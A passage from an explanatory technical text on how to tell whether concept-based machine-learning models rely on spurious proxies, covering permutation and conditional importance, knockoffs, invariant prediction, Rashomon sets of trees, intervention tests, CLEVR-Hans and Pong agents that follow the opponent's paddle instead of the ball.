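Correlation can also make a score too low. Hooker and Mentch prove that in a linear model with squared error, an input's permutation importance is proportional to the square of its weight. If the learner splits a temperature weight of 1 equally between two identical columns, each column has a quarter of the original importance. With five identical columns, each has 4%. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) describes a similar effect in forests, where a variable's importance depends on how many others are correlated with it. When the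 tester shuffles one copy, the trees that use the other copies still predict well.

Another common test removes an input, retrains the model and measures the loss in accuracy. If two inputs are exact copies, removing either one causes no loss, so each seems unimportant. Someone who then deletes both will lose the information altogether. In the terms of the first section, the copies are weakly relevant, and testing one input at a time can't show that the model needs one of them.

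One remedy is to shuffle correlated inputs together. *Interpretable Models via Pairwise permutations algorithm* (2021) does this for every pair of inputs and corrects an input's individual score more strongly when the correlation is higher. A group score shows how much the model relies on the group, but not which input in the group is a cause and which is its proxy.

### Shuffling among similar examples

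Conditional permutation avoids impossible cases by replacing an input only with values that are plausible given the other inputs. For yes-or-no concepts, the tester can shuffle colour separately among objects detected as squares and among the rest. For numerical inputs, one can predict Xⱼ from the other inputs and shuffle the prediction errors, although this relies on the errors being independent of those inputs. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) defines the score as

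½ E[L(f(X⁽ʲ⁾), Y) − L(f(X), Y)],

where X⁽ʲ⁾ is the original example with Xⱼ redrawn from its distribution given the other inputs, without using the label. A positive score means that the model gets information about the label from Xⱼ that the other inputs don't supply.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeated Hooker and Mentch's test with ten inputs. When the shuffling respected the correlations between inputs, the scores came close to the known true values and were lower than those from unrestricted shuffling. *TRIP* (2025) proposes a test for inflated scores. In its simulations, plain permutation scores were much higher than conditional ones for correlated inputs and about the same for independent ones. A large gap between the two scores is therefore a useful warning that the plain score may be inflated.

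Attaching a p-value to a conditional score is harder. According to *Semi-knockoffs* (2026), standard t-tests are invalid for this because the score's variance vanishes when the input is irrelevant. Exact copies also remain a problem, since each copy determines the other, leaving nothing to shuffle. *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (2024) warns that a related conditional measure can mislead even at moderate correlations, and suggests grouping correlated inputs or keeping one from each group.

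The word "conditional" has another meaning in the literature on Shapley values, which divide credit among inputs. There, an input gets credit for what it reveals about the other inputs. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) includes a simulation in which the model doesn't use X₂. The marginal importance of X₂ is exactly zero, but its conditional importance is 1.28 because it is correlated with an input that the model does use. A reader who takes the 1.28 as evidence of reliance would wrongly conclude that the model uses X₂.

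### How a noisy detector hides a proxy

Conditional tests seem well suited to finding proxies. If colour predicts the label only because it is correlated with shape, it should add nothing once shape is known. This is true of the actual shape but not of the detector's output:

| Held fixed | Label 1 among red objects | Label 1 among other objects |
|---|---|---|
| actual square | 100% | 100% |
| actual circle | 0% | 0% |
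| detected as square | 99.4% | 32.1% |
| detected as not square | 67.9% | 0.6% |

Most of the red objects detected as "not square" are squares that the detector missed, so colour helps identify its mistakes. A conditional test that uses the detected concepts therefore correctly shows that colour adds information about the label. This result is not evidence that colour belongs in the rule, because colour is a proxy for the missed shape and not a cause of the label.

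The conditional permutation score has the same problem. Shuffling colour among objects with the same detector output lowers the accuracy of "if red, predict 1" from 95% to about 79%, so colour appears to contribute independently. If the tester instead shuffles colour among objects of the same actual shape, accuracy stays at 95%, because 95% of the squares are still red and 95% of the circles are not. The score is then zero, which is correct in that colour adds no information about the label once the actual shape is known. But it would be misleading about the model, since the rule uses only colour.

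Measurement error has long caused this problem in other fields. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. In their simulated data for 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt left a highly significant correlation of 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times with the ratings, they found a spurious link 92% of the time.

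Larger samples make false positives more likely, because they make it easier to detect the part of the correlation that the noisy control leaves behind. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test with a nominal error rate of 5% would wrongly credit an input with a contribution of its own. Reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that comes from the property itself:

| Sample size | Correlation of the control with the input and the outcome | Reliability 0.4 | Reliability 0.8 |
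|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The error rate rises down the table even as the correlations weaken. This is a realistic concern for concept-based models, which are often trained on thousands of examples and whose detectors can be wrong quite often.

A better detector reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. With an error of 2%, 28% of the red objects detected as "not square" would have label 1, compared with 0.1% of the others. In simulations of gene activity, *Efficient and accurate causal inference with hidden confounders from genome-transcriptome variation data* (2016) found that a conditional independence test could fail when measurement error made up only 10% of the variance of the variable it controlled for.

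Controlling for a noisy concept is still usually better than not controlling for it. Zhang and Lee (2024), in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*, prove that doing so reduces bias in many realistic situations. For the coloured shapes, the share with label 1 differs by 90 percentage points between red and other objects. Controlling for detected shape reduces this difference to 67 points, though the correct figure is zero.

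The most direct solution is to label the actual shape in a sample of objects and repeat the test with those labels. If the detector's error rate is known, one can also calculate how well colour should predict the label through the detector's mistakes alone. With an error rate of 10%, independent of colour, 67.9% of the red objects detected as "not square" should be squares. This equals the share with label 1, so the detector's errors fully account for colour's predictive power. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which apply the same idea to numerical measurements but also depend on correct assumptions about the errors.

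### Knockoffs

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of an input that has the same correlations with the other inputs but carries no extra information about the label. It serves as a control. If a learner finds the real input no more useful than its knockoff, the real input's apparent usefulness may come entirely from its correlations. *Controlled Variable Selection from Summary Statistics Only* (2024) gives two formal conditions, where X̃ stands for the knockoffs:

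1. Swapping any input with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all inputs and knockoffs unchanged.
2. X̃ is independent of the label Y once the real inputs X are known.

The procedure takes the labelled data and a model of how the inputs are distributed. The tester generates the knockoffs, trains a learner on the real and synthetic inputs together, and calculates Wⱼ, the importance of input j minus that of its knockoff. For an irrelevant input, Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to chance. A common version selects inputs with Wⱼ ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

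(1 + number of inputs with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of inputs with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q.

This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant inputs among those selected, at or below q. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) introduced the method for linear models with at least as many examples as inputs. *Panning for Gold* (2016) extended it to any relationship between inputs and label, and to data with more inputs than examples.

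The method is better suited to searching through thousands of genes than to checking a short rule. With q at 10%, the formula selects either no inputs or at least ten, so it would select none of the conditions in a three-condition rule, however good they were. The selection can also change with the random draw of the knockoffs. *Improving the Stability of the Knockoff Procedure* (2018) uses several knockoffs per input to reduce this effect.

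Good knockoffs are hard to make for concepts. According to *The Terminating-Random Experiments Selector* (2021), they are easy to construct only when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, which yes-or-no concepts don't. The usual approximation for other inputs has not been proven to control false discoveries. However, *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) proves that false discoveries increase only in proportion to the errors in modelling each input given the others.

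Even perfect knockoffs don't solve the problem of the noisy detector. A knockoff of colour based on detected shape would be "red" for 86% of the objects detected as squares and 14% of the others. It would match the label on about 79% of objects, while the real colour matches it on 95%, so the real colour would look better than its knockoff. A knockoff based on the actual shape would match the label on 95%, like the real colour. *Panning for Gold* aims to find the smallest set of inputs that makes all the others uninformative about the label. Given only the detectors' outputs, that set includes colour.

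### Testing several concepts together

All the conditional tests so far compare colour with the label. To check whether the model relies on colour, one can also test whether its output depends on colour once other concepts are known. In deep networks, the usual tool is a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict a concept from the values in one layer. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains information about the concept, but this may be only because the concept is correlated with something else that the network uses.

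*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by analysing many concepts at once. The method needs a trained network and a set of examples labelled with the concepts and the outcome. It finds combinations of concepts that vary with the values in a layer of the network, then calculates how much of that layer's variance each concept explains. When several concepts could explain the same variance, the method attributes it to the strongest contributor. It treats the outcome as another candidate, so it should attribute little variance to a concept that is merely correlated with the outcome. It also reports the share of variance that neither the concepts nor the outcome explains.

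They first tested it on artificial images with a pool of 100 concepts, only 15 of which influenced the networks. The error measure runs from 0 for perfect agreement with the true importances to 1 for complete disagreement:

| Part of the network | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| two layers before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| last layer before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

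When Rane and colleagues raised the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6, the importance of irrelevant concepts, as measured by probes, grew by a factor of 8 to 12. ICON's scores hardly changed. But at the output, an ordinary regression measure did slightly better than ICON, so this simpler method may be enough for a rule learner with a single output.

They also trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without any microscope artefact, so it couldn't have learned to use the artefact. They then tested it on images where the artefact was correlated with melanoma. ICON gave the artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers at every level of correlation, while the probe gave it up to 12%.

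ICON identified sex as a shortcut in a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60% accuracy. When the researchers retrained the network on a subsample in which sex was not correlated with drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The drop supports the finding, although some of it could be due to the smaller sample.

A second brain network predicted age. The probe ranked employment status as the most important concept after age, but a conditional independence test found no significant link between employment status and the prediction once age and the other concepts were known. The test found links for three concepts, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age. Their scores were tiny, at 0.4% of the variance or less.

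For the rule "if red, predict 1", colour explains all the variation in the output, so ICON would identify the rule's reliance on colour. But ICON assigns shared variance to the strongest contributor by convention, so when two concepts are nearly identical, one may get almost all the credit. ICON can also miss concepts that a layer encodes nonlinearly. Rane and colleagues recommend following ICON with other tests because it relies on observed correlations.

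### Comparing environments

Another way to find proxies is to compare environments, such as hospitals or factories, in which correlations may differ. The relationship between a label and its direct causes should be the same in each, while the relationship between the label and a proxy may change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this into a procedure called invariant causal prediction:

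1. For every possible set of inputs, including the empty set, test whether the label depends on those inputs in the same way in every environment.
2. Keep only the inputs that appear in every set that passes.

For example, one can fit a single regression to the combined data and compare the average size and spread of its errors between environments. If each test has an error rate of α, then with probability at least 1 − α the procedure returns only direct causes. This holds because the set of all direct causes passes its test with at least that probability, and when it does, no input outside it can appear in every set that passes. The guarantee assumes that the causes determine the label in the same way in every environment, and the basic version also assumes that no hidden variables affect both the causes and the label.

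Suppose a second factory paints half of its objects red regardless of shape, and 70% of its objects are squares. The table gives the share with label 1 for one group from each set of inputs:

| Inputs in the set | Group compared | First factory | Second factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all objects | 50% | 70% |
| colour | red objects | 95% | 70% |
| actual shape | squares | 100% | 100% |
| actual shape and colour | red squares | 100% | 100% |
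| detected shape | detected as square | 90% | 95.5% |
| detected shape and colour | red, detected as square | 99.4% | 95.5% |

If the inputs are actual shape and colour, two sets pass, and shape is the only input in both. The procedure therefore returns shape.

This works only because the factories differ both in how strongly colour is correlated with shape and in their share of squares. If both factories painted 95% of squares and 5% of circles red and made equal numbers of each, colour would predict the label equally well in both, and no comparison could show that it was spurious. If only the share of squares were the same, at 50% in both factories, the empty set would also pass and the procedure would return nothing, although the table would still show that colour's reliability had changed.

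Environments that differ only in something unrelated, such as the size of the objects, do not help. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) notes that the procedure tests only the environments in the data and that its power depends on them. Peters and colleagues prove that adding an environment never shrinks the set of causes that ideal data would identify. With a single environment, that set is always empty.

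If the inputs are detected shape and colour, no set of inputs passes the test in the example. The detector works equally well in both factories, but squares are more common in the second, so an object detected as a square there is more likely to be one. Comparing objects within each class avoids this problem. The detector recognises 90% of the squares in both factories, while the share of squares that are red falls from 95% in the first to 50% in the second.

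A condition's relationship with the label can also change when the condition is a real cause. Asthma, for example, makes pneumonia more dangerous. Comparing a hospital that sends all asthma patients to intensive care with one that sends none would show that the earlier rule "asthma lowers risk" is unreliable. It wouldn't show that asthma is irrelevant, because the difference comes from a treatment the data don't record. If every hospital followed the same practice, the comparison wouldn't show that the rule is unreliable.

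The number of sets limits this method in practice. Twenty concepts give about a million sets, and the 112 bird attributes give far too many to test. Peters and colleagues suggest first selecting a smaller group of inputs by their predictive value. The guarantee then falls to 1 − 2α, provided this selection keeps all the causes with probability at least 1 − α. As the coloured shapes show, a strong proxy can displace a poorly measured cause at this stage.

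### Reliance across equally accurate models

A high permutation score for one tree may only reflect which of several correlated inputs the learner happened to pick. To address this, *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) introduced model class reliance, which gives the lowest and highest importance of an input across the Rashomon set, the group of models that are nearly as good as the best one. Every good model relies on the input if the lowest value is high, and none does if the highest value is near zero.

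Calculating the exact range for trees requires finding all the good trees, which is difficult because there are so many candidates. With ten yes-or-no inputs and a maximum depth of four, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) solve this with a program called TreeFARMS, described in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*. It scores a tree by its error rate plus λ for each leaf, and keeps every tree whose score is at most 1 + ε times the best. It can skip most of the search by discarding partly built trees whose scores are already too high for any completed version to qualify.

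On one standard dataset, TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ good trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a method that samples trees at random found 488 different ones, and other common methods found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these methods weren't good enough to belong to the set.

Xin and colleagues also calculated the exact ranges on two datasets. All the good trees for predicting whether someone would accept a coupon for a bar relied most on how often that person already went to bars. In data on reoffending, several inputs based on the number of prior offences were very important in some of the good trees.

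For the coloured shapes, with λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the set of good trees depends on the detector's error:

| Detector error | Good trees | Importance of colour | Importance of detected shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | colour only | 0.45 | 0 |
| 5% | colour only, or shape only | 0 to 0.45 | 0 to 0.45 |
| 2% | shape only | 0 | 0.48 |

In the middle row, the wide ranges show that colour and shape can replace each other, which a test of a single tree would miss. Someone who knows that colour is irrelevant can choose the tree that uses shape without losing accuracy. In the top row, colour would look indispensable because every good tree uses it. The shape tree is too inaccurate to be in the set, and comparing more trees doesn't correct for a poor detector.

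A range also doesn't show which inputs replace each other. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) addresses this by plotting the importance of several inputs together for each good model. For a cause and its proxy, the plot would show that models that rely more on one rely less on the other.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) measured how misleading a single tree can be about which inputs matter. For each dataset, it ranked the inputs by how much worse the best trees performed without them, first using only the best tree and then using the best 10,000. The two rankings had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 on only five datasets. On one dataset, the correlation was 0.02, so the best tree's ranking was almost unrelated to the ranking from the best 10,000. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised the number of datasets reaching 0.7 from five to 17. The five most important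 inputs were more stable, with an overlap score of at least 0.8 out of 1 on 19 datasets even for a single tree.

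## Detecting spurious conditions by changing the input

In the original squares-and-circles data, only 50 of the 1,000 objects are red circles or squares of another colour. Tests on recorded data must rely on these few cases or recombine recorded values. A tester who can change the objects and rerun the model doesn't have this limitation. If the tester paints every red object blue and every other object red, every prediction of the rule "if red, predict 1" flips, and its accuracy falls from 95% to 5%. The predictions of the rule "if square, predict 1" don't change, provided the paint doesn't affect the shape detector.

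Repainting also measures partial reliance on colour. The rule "if red and square, predict 1" changes its prediction only for the objects detected as squares, which are half of the total. If a tree tests colour but predicts the same class on both sides of the test, repainting does not change its predictions.

### Changing a concept or changing the object

A tester can make a change at either of the two stages of a concept-based model. An internal test overwrites a concept value, for example by setting "red" from 1 to 0, and runs only the inference layer f again. An input test changes the object itself and runs both the concept detectors g and f. If ĉ is the list of detected values, the comparisons are:

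- internal test: f(ĉ) with f(ĉ′), where ĉ′ is ĉ with a value overwritten
- input test: f(g(x)) with f(g(x′)), where x′ is the changed object

Internal tests take less work because they need no new objects. Koh and colleagues made this kind of change when they corrected knee findings. But internal tests check only the inference layer, so they can miss a fault in a detector. In the third model below, the "square" detector outputs 1 for every red object and 0 for every other object, while all the other detectors are perfect.

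| Model | Overwrite "red" | Overwrite "square" | Repaint the object | Change its shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "if red, predict 1" | all flip | none flip | all flip | none flip |
| "if square, predict 1", detector responds to shape | none flip | all flip | none flip | all flip |
| "if square, predict 1", detector responds to colour | none flip | all flip | all flip | none flip |

The last two models have the same inference layer, so no internal test can distinguish them. The third model passes the internal test for colour, although colour determines all its predictions.

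The tester can locate the fault by comparing the concept values before and after repainting. In the first model, "red" changes, as it should, and the fault is that the rule uses it. In the third, "square" changes although the object's shape is the same, so the fault is in the detector. Deleting the concept "red" from the third model would not fix this. *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention* warns that removing an unwanted concept after training is not enough if the concept detector is incomplete or entangled.

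The same gap affects formal verification, in which a program proves that a model obeys a rule. Marconato and colleagues give the example of checking that a self-driving car always stops for pedestrians on the road. A proof can show that the car stops whenever the concept "pedestrian" is 1. If the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't show that the car stops for real pedestrians.

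The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. In the earlier example, where size affects two concepts and the effects cancel, overwriting the size concept flips the prediction, but enlarging the object doesn't.

### What the tests can't supply

Repainting flips every prediction of the first model in the table, and changing the shape flips every prediction of the second. Both tests measure only how much a model relies on a property. Only the first result reveals a fault, because the label is defined by shape and a circle painted red is still a circle.

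Changing "asthma" from yes to no in the pneumonia data would raise the predicted risk of death, but this measures only how much the model relies on asthma. Evidence about how asthma affects patients has to come from medical knowledge or a real experiment.

Repainting alone is also too easy a test, because a model that predicts 1 for every object passes it. The tester also needs changes that alter the correct answer but preserve the irrelevant cues. *Evaluating Multi-modal Language Models Through Concept Hacking* uses such changes in 45 pairs of experiments to test 209 models that process images and text. One original image shows a bridge of constant width that only appears to narrow in the distance. In the altered version, the bridge actually narrows. A model that has only learned that bridges have a constant width would be right about the original and wrong about the altered version. For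 the coloured shapes, the equivalent is to turn red squares into red circles. The colour rule would still predict 1 and would be wrong every time.

### Crossed test sets

Another option is to build a test set that contains every combination of the relevant and irrelevant properties. With a shape detector that is wrong on 10% of objects, the accuracy of three rules would be:

| Rule for predicting 1 | Red squares | Other squares | Red circles | Other circles | Average |
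|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| detected as square | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| red and detected as square | 90% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 70% |

The separate columns are more informative than the average. A poor shape detector could produce an accuracy of 70%, but 0% on squares of other colours is the result expected from a rule that requires red.

The simplest way to build such a set is to select the rare combinations from existing data. But the original data contain only 25 objects of each rare kind, and an accuracy near 50% measured on 25 objects has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Designers can get more examples by generating new images or editing existing ones. They also need a test set with the same correlations as the training data, because a low score on the crossed set is evidence of a shortcut only if the model does well when the correlations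 hold.

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) illustrates this with handwritten digits. Each digit has its own colour in the training data, and the test data shuffle or invert the colours. A simple network classified 100% of the training images correctly but only 23% of the test images. In one case, it classified a zero as a nine because the zero had the colour of the training nines. A heat map of the important pixels correctly highlighted the digit, but it couldn't show that the network was relying on colour, because the digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

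### CLEVR-Hans

Stammer and colleagues built a larger test of this kind, called CLEVR-Hans. The name combines CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple solid objects, and Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes:

| Class | Objects that define it | Training and validation images | Test images |
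|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large cube and large cylinder | the large cube is always grey | the large cube can be any colour |
| 2 | small sphere and small metal cube | the small sphere is always metal | the small sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | large blue sphere and small yellow sphere | no added correlation | no change |

Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images, and no image satisfies the full definition of more than one class. CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of them with added correlations. Some of its definitions also depend on where objects are.

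A later rule-learning paper, *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025), describes the test as checking whether a system learns the most general rules or more specific ones. The rules "large cube and large cylinder" and "large grey cube and large cylinder" fit the training images of class 1 equally well. A penalty on the number of conditions would favour the first, more general rule because it has one fewer condition.

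Stammer and colleagues compared an ordinary image network with a two-stage model. The first stage lists each object's properties, such as size, shape, material and colour, and the second, also a neural network, predicts the class from this list.

| Data | Model | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | image network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | two-stage model | 98.6% | 81.7% |
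| CLEVR-Hans7 | image network | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | two-stage model | 96.9% | 91.0% |

The two-stage model did better than the image network but still relied on the added correlations. On CLEVR-Hans3, its test accuracy was 53% for class 1. The overall figure is an average over the three classes, so the other two must have averaged about 96%, and most of the drop came from the grey cube. Grey was also the main difficulty for the image network, which had little trouble with the metal sphere. Both correlations were perfect in training, so the strength of a correlation alone doesn't predict whether a model will rely on it.

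The detector in the two-stage model had been trained beforehand on ordinary CLEVR scenes, without the added correlations. Stammer and colleagues therefore assumed that it was almost perfect and attributed the errors mainly to the second stage. *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2024) shows that a detector trained on CLEVR-Hans images can do much worse. After training on 70,000 ordinary CLEVR images, its detector listed every object and property correctly in 93% of test images. After training on the 9,000 CLEVR-Hans images, it did so in only 41%. Rules learned from 250 examples were 100% accurate with the first detector and 83% accurate with the second, and doubling the number of examples barely helped. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correlations, because the second detector also had far fewer training images.

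A high score on CLEVR-Hans may therefore depend on what a system was given in advance. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) scored above 98% on every part of CLEVR-Hans3, but it was given the correct class rules. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) attributes the high accuracy of another system, NEUMANN, to carefully designed background knowledge and a detector trained on CLEVR. Neither result is evidence that a learner would ignore the grey cube without such help.

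### Birds with one feature changed

Koh and colleagues tested their bird model only on species it had seen in training. A model could do well on that test by recognising the species and outputting its usual concepts. For *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) therefore made images of birds with one feature changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. For this bird, a concept bottleneck model output exactly the same concepts as for an ordinary blue jay, including "blue crown".

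The collection has 38,400 generated images, 50 for each of 768 combinations of a species and a new feature. Bader and colleagues found that several concept bottleneck models and leading image-text models couldn't reliably detect the changed features. This agrees with Raman and colleagues' finding that bird detectors predict a tail's colour from the head and body.

This input test checks only the detector. We can tell the correct answer for "yellow crown" without deciding whether a blue jay with a yellow crown is still a blue jay.

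### How agents played Pong without following the ball

Crossed tests are also useful for programs that act. In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and a player scores when the other misses. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play the Atari version against the computer. These agents are programs that learn by trial and error which moves raise their score.

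Their agents choose a move in three steps. They first get a list of the objects on the screen with properties such as position and colour, then calculate relations such as the vertical distance between two objects, and finally pick a move. A small neural network learned this last step, and the researchers converted the network into a readable decision tree. The agents won by 17.2 points on average, compared with 16.4 for ordinary deep networks and 14.6 for a human reference player.

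These scores gave no sign of a problem, but when Delfosse and colleagues read the path the tree followed for one position, they found that the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then examined the opponent, which is programmed to follow the ball's height with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, sampled every ten frames, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. An agent could therefore meet the ball by copying the height of its opponent's paddle.

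To confirm this, they tested the trained agents on two altered versions of the game. In NoEnemy, the opponent is invisible but still plays. In LazyEnemy, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, so its paddle no longer tracks the ball on its way to the agent. In NoEnemy, the scores of both the tree-based agents and the deep networks fell to the level of random play.

The deep networks had made the same mistake, but nobody could read it from their weights. Maps of the important parts of the screen highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed sensible. But such a map looks the same whether the agent uses the opponent's position to aim its shots or to locate the ball.

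Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agents relied more on the paddle than on the ball because the ball flickers on the screen, which would make it a less reliable input. This would resemble the noisy shape detector, where the model relies on colour because it can observe colour more accurately. The explanation is less certain for the tree-based agents, because the researchers took the objects' positions from the game's memory.

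Agents trained without any information about the opponent could play both the normal game and NoEnemy, so the altered game is not too hard to play. The other agents may still have failed in NoEnemy because a screen with one paddle confused them. LazyEnemy tests this possibility better because both paddles remain visible.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, make such alterations by changing values in the game's memory as it runs, because the original code isn't public. For LazyEnemy, they read the ball's horizontal speed from memory and, whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, reset the opponent's vertical position to its previous value.

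They extended the approach to more than 220 variations of 33 games. A lower score could mean that a variation is harder, so they concentrated on variations that should make a game no harder for people. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a road, one variation stops all the cars. About 130 people practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation. Their scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. Even the most robust type of deep network lost more than half its performance on 10 of them. Tree-based agents like those of Delfosse and colleagues did better, with losses below 30% on nine games, but they also failed many variations that changed how the game worked.

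The people always played the variation last, so practice may explain part of their improvement. A drop in an agent's score also doesn't identify the shortcut, and may only mean that the agent has never seen a road with stationary cars. The evidence for Pong is stronger because the researchers read the condition in the tree, measured the correlation that made it useful, and then broke that correlation.

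### Encoding a concept and relying on it

Most neural networks have no tree to read, so researchers look for concepts in their internal values. Finding a concept there is not evidence that the network uses it. According to *Use and usability* (2026), an internal state represents something in the weakest sense if it carries information about that thing, whether or not the information affects behaviour. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and the first layers of an image network represent almost everything in the image, including its irrelevant parts.

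Rane and colleagues also followed the microscope artefact through the layers of two skin-cancer classifiers, the one trained without it and one that had learned to use it from training images in which 40% of the melanomas had it. The early layers of both networks encoded the artefact when it appeared in test images. The first network filtered it out starting at the fourth layer before the output, while in the second it kept a large share of the importance all the way to the output. A tester who examined only an early layer would have suspected both networks.

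*Representation Is Not Reliance*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, makes a similar comparison using concepts that were not named in advance. It uses an automated search to find visual patterns in an image model trained with a shortcut. These patterns predicted the label while the shortcut correlation held and lost their predictive value when it changed. The paper then looks for the same patterns in a model trained without the shortcut. They were still clearly separable and in coherent parts of the image, and they predicted the label when the test data had the shortcut correlation. They would therefore look suspicious even in a model that could not have learned the shortcut.

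The paper tests for reliance on the shortcut by weakening the patterns and measuring the effect on predictions. Weakening them changed how much the predictions relied on the shortcut. This method is like the internal test for concept-based models, except that the tester first has to find the concept. The patterns remained traceable through most layers and became weaker only in the final stage, where the network pools spatial detail before classifying the image.

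However, the way a network encodes a shortcut can provide some evidence about whether the network relies on it. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trained small language models on data in which superficial features, such as capital letters, predicted the label. When capitalisation matched the label in 99% of the training examples, one model's accuracy on normal text fell from 93.2% to 49.0%. Singh uses probes to find the directions in the model's internal values that correspond to the shortcut and to the task, and reports that overlap between them is a reliable sign of harmful reliance. This doesn't contradict the other results, because overlap is a stronger condition than the presence of a concept. Overlap may not reveal every shortcut, since the two directions were almost at right angles for a shortcut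 based on a speaker label.

### Edits that change too much

An input test can mislead if the edit changes more than the intended feature. Suppose that repainting an object also blurs its edges, and that this changes the shape detector's output for 6% of objects. Repainting then flips 6% of the predictions of "if square, predict 1", although neither the rule nor the detector uses colour. The tester can check for this by repainting each object in its original colour with the same tool. If this also flips about 6% of the predictions, the cause is the editing, not the colour.

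Image generators may also fail to make the requested change at all. When Bader and colleagues asked one for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it drew the usual blue crown. They solved this by generating two images together from the same random noise, one of the altered blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. The generator creates an image by removing noise in many steps. At each step, the method averages the noise predictions for the two images where they are similar and keeps them separate where they differ. It gradually loosens this link until each image develops on its own.

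For each combination of species and feature, the researchers generated 500 images, used another model to check the new feature, and kept the 50 images on which that model was most confident. People then looked at 40 images for each feature. The researchers dropped features that were right in fewer than 90% of these images, along with combinations in which other parts of the bird had changed too much, leaving 768 of the original 1,485 combinations. This selection favours images in which the new feature is easy to recognise, so unclear images probably don't explain the concept models' failures. The remaining images may still contain smaller unintended changes.

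### Combinations that can't occur

Internal tests can easily create impossible objects. If a model has separate concepts for "red" and "blue", setting "red" to 1 for a blue object makes it both colours. The inference layer has never received such values, so its output may be arbitrary. The tester should also set "blue" to 0. Similarly, if a medical record gives the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the tester has to change both values. No correct answer exists for the pregnant men in Hooker and Mentch's example, so a strange prediction for them isn't a mistake.

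A crossed test set needs combinations that are possible and have a definite label but are absent from the training data. One example is a large red cube next to a large cylinder, which never occurs in the training images for class 1 of CLEVR-Hans3.

Some properties can't be separated within the task. Every square has right angles and no circle does, so repainting or resizing the shapes won't reveal whether a model relies on "square" or on "right angles". Telling them apart requires a new shape, such as a long rectangle, which has right angles but isn't a square. The task defines labels only for squares and circles, so someone first has to decide which label a rectangle should get.

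## What happens when a spurious concept is removed

Deleting a redundant condition leaves every prediction unchanged (see the section on trees), but deleting a proxy should change some of them. The resulting change in accuracy can be used to check whether the condition was a proxy.

In the squares-and-circles data, a learner without access to "red" learns "if square, predict 1". If the shape detector is wrong on 10% of objects, removing "red" lowers accuracy from 95% to 90% in the first factory but raises it from 50% to 90% in the second, which paints half of its objects red regardless of shape. If the detector is wrong on only 2% of objects and someone removes "square" by mistake, accuracy falls from 98% to 95% in the first factory and from 98% to 50% in the second. Both removals cause a small loss in the first factory, so the mistake can be detected only with data from the second.

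Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy alongside the average. They divide the test examples by label and shortcut, for example into waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land, and report the lowest group accuracy.

### Deleting the concept

The cheapest remedy is to drop the condition from the rules or, in a linear layer, to set the concept's weight to zero. Whether this helps depends on the rest of the model:

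| Model | After deleting "red" | Accuracy in the second factory |
|---|---|---|
| "if red and square, predict 1" | "if square, predict 1" | rises from 70% to 90% |
| "if red, predict 1" | the same class for every object | stays at 50% |
| "if square, predict 1", detector responds to colour | no change | stays at 50% |

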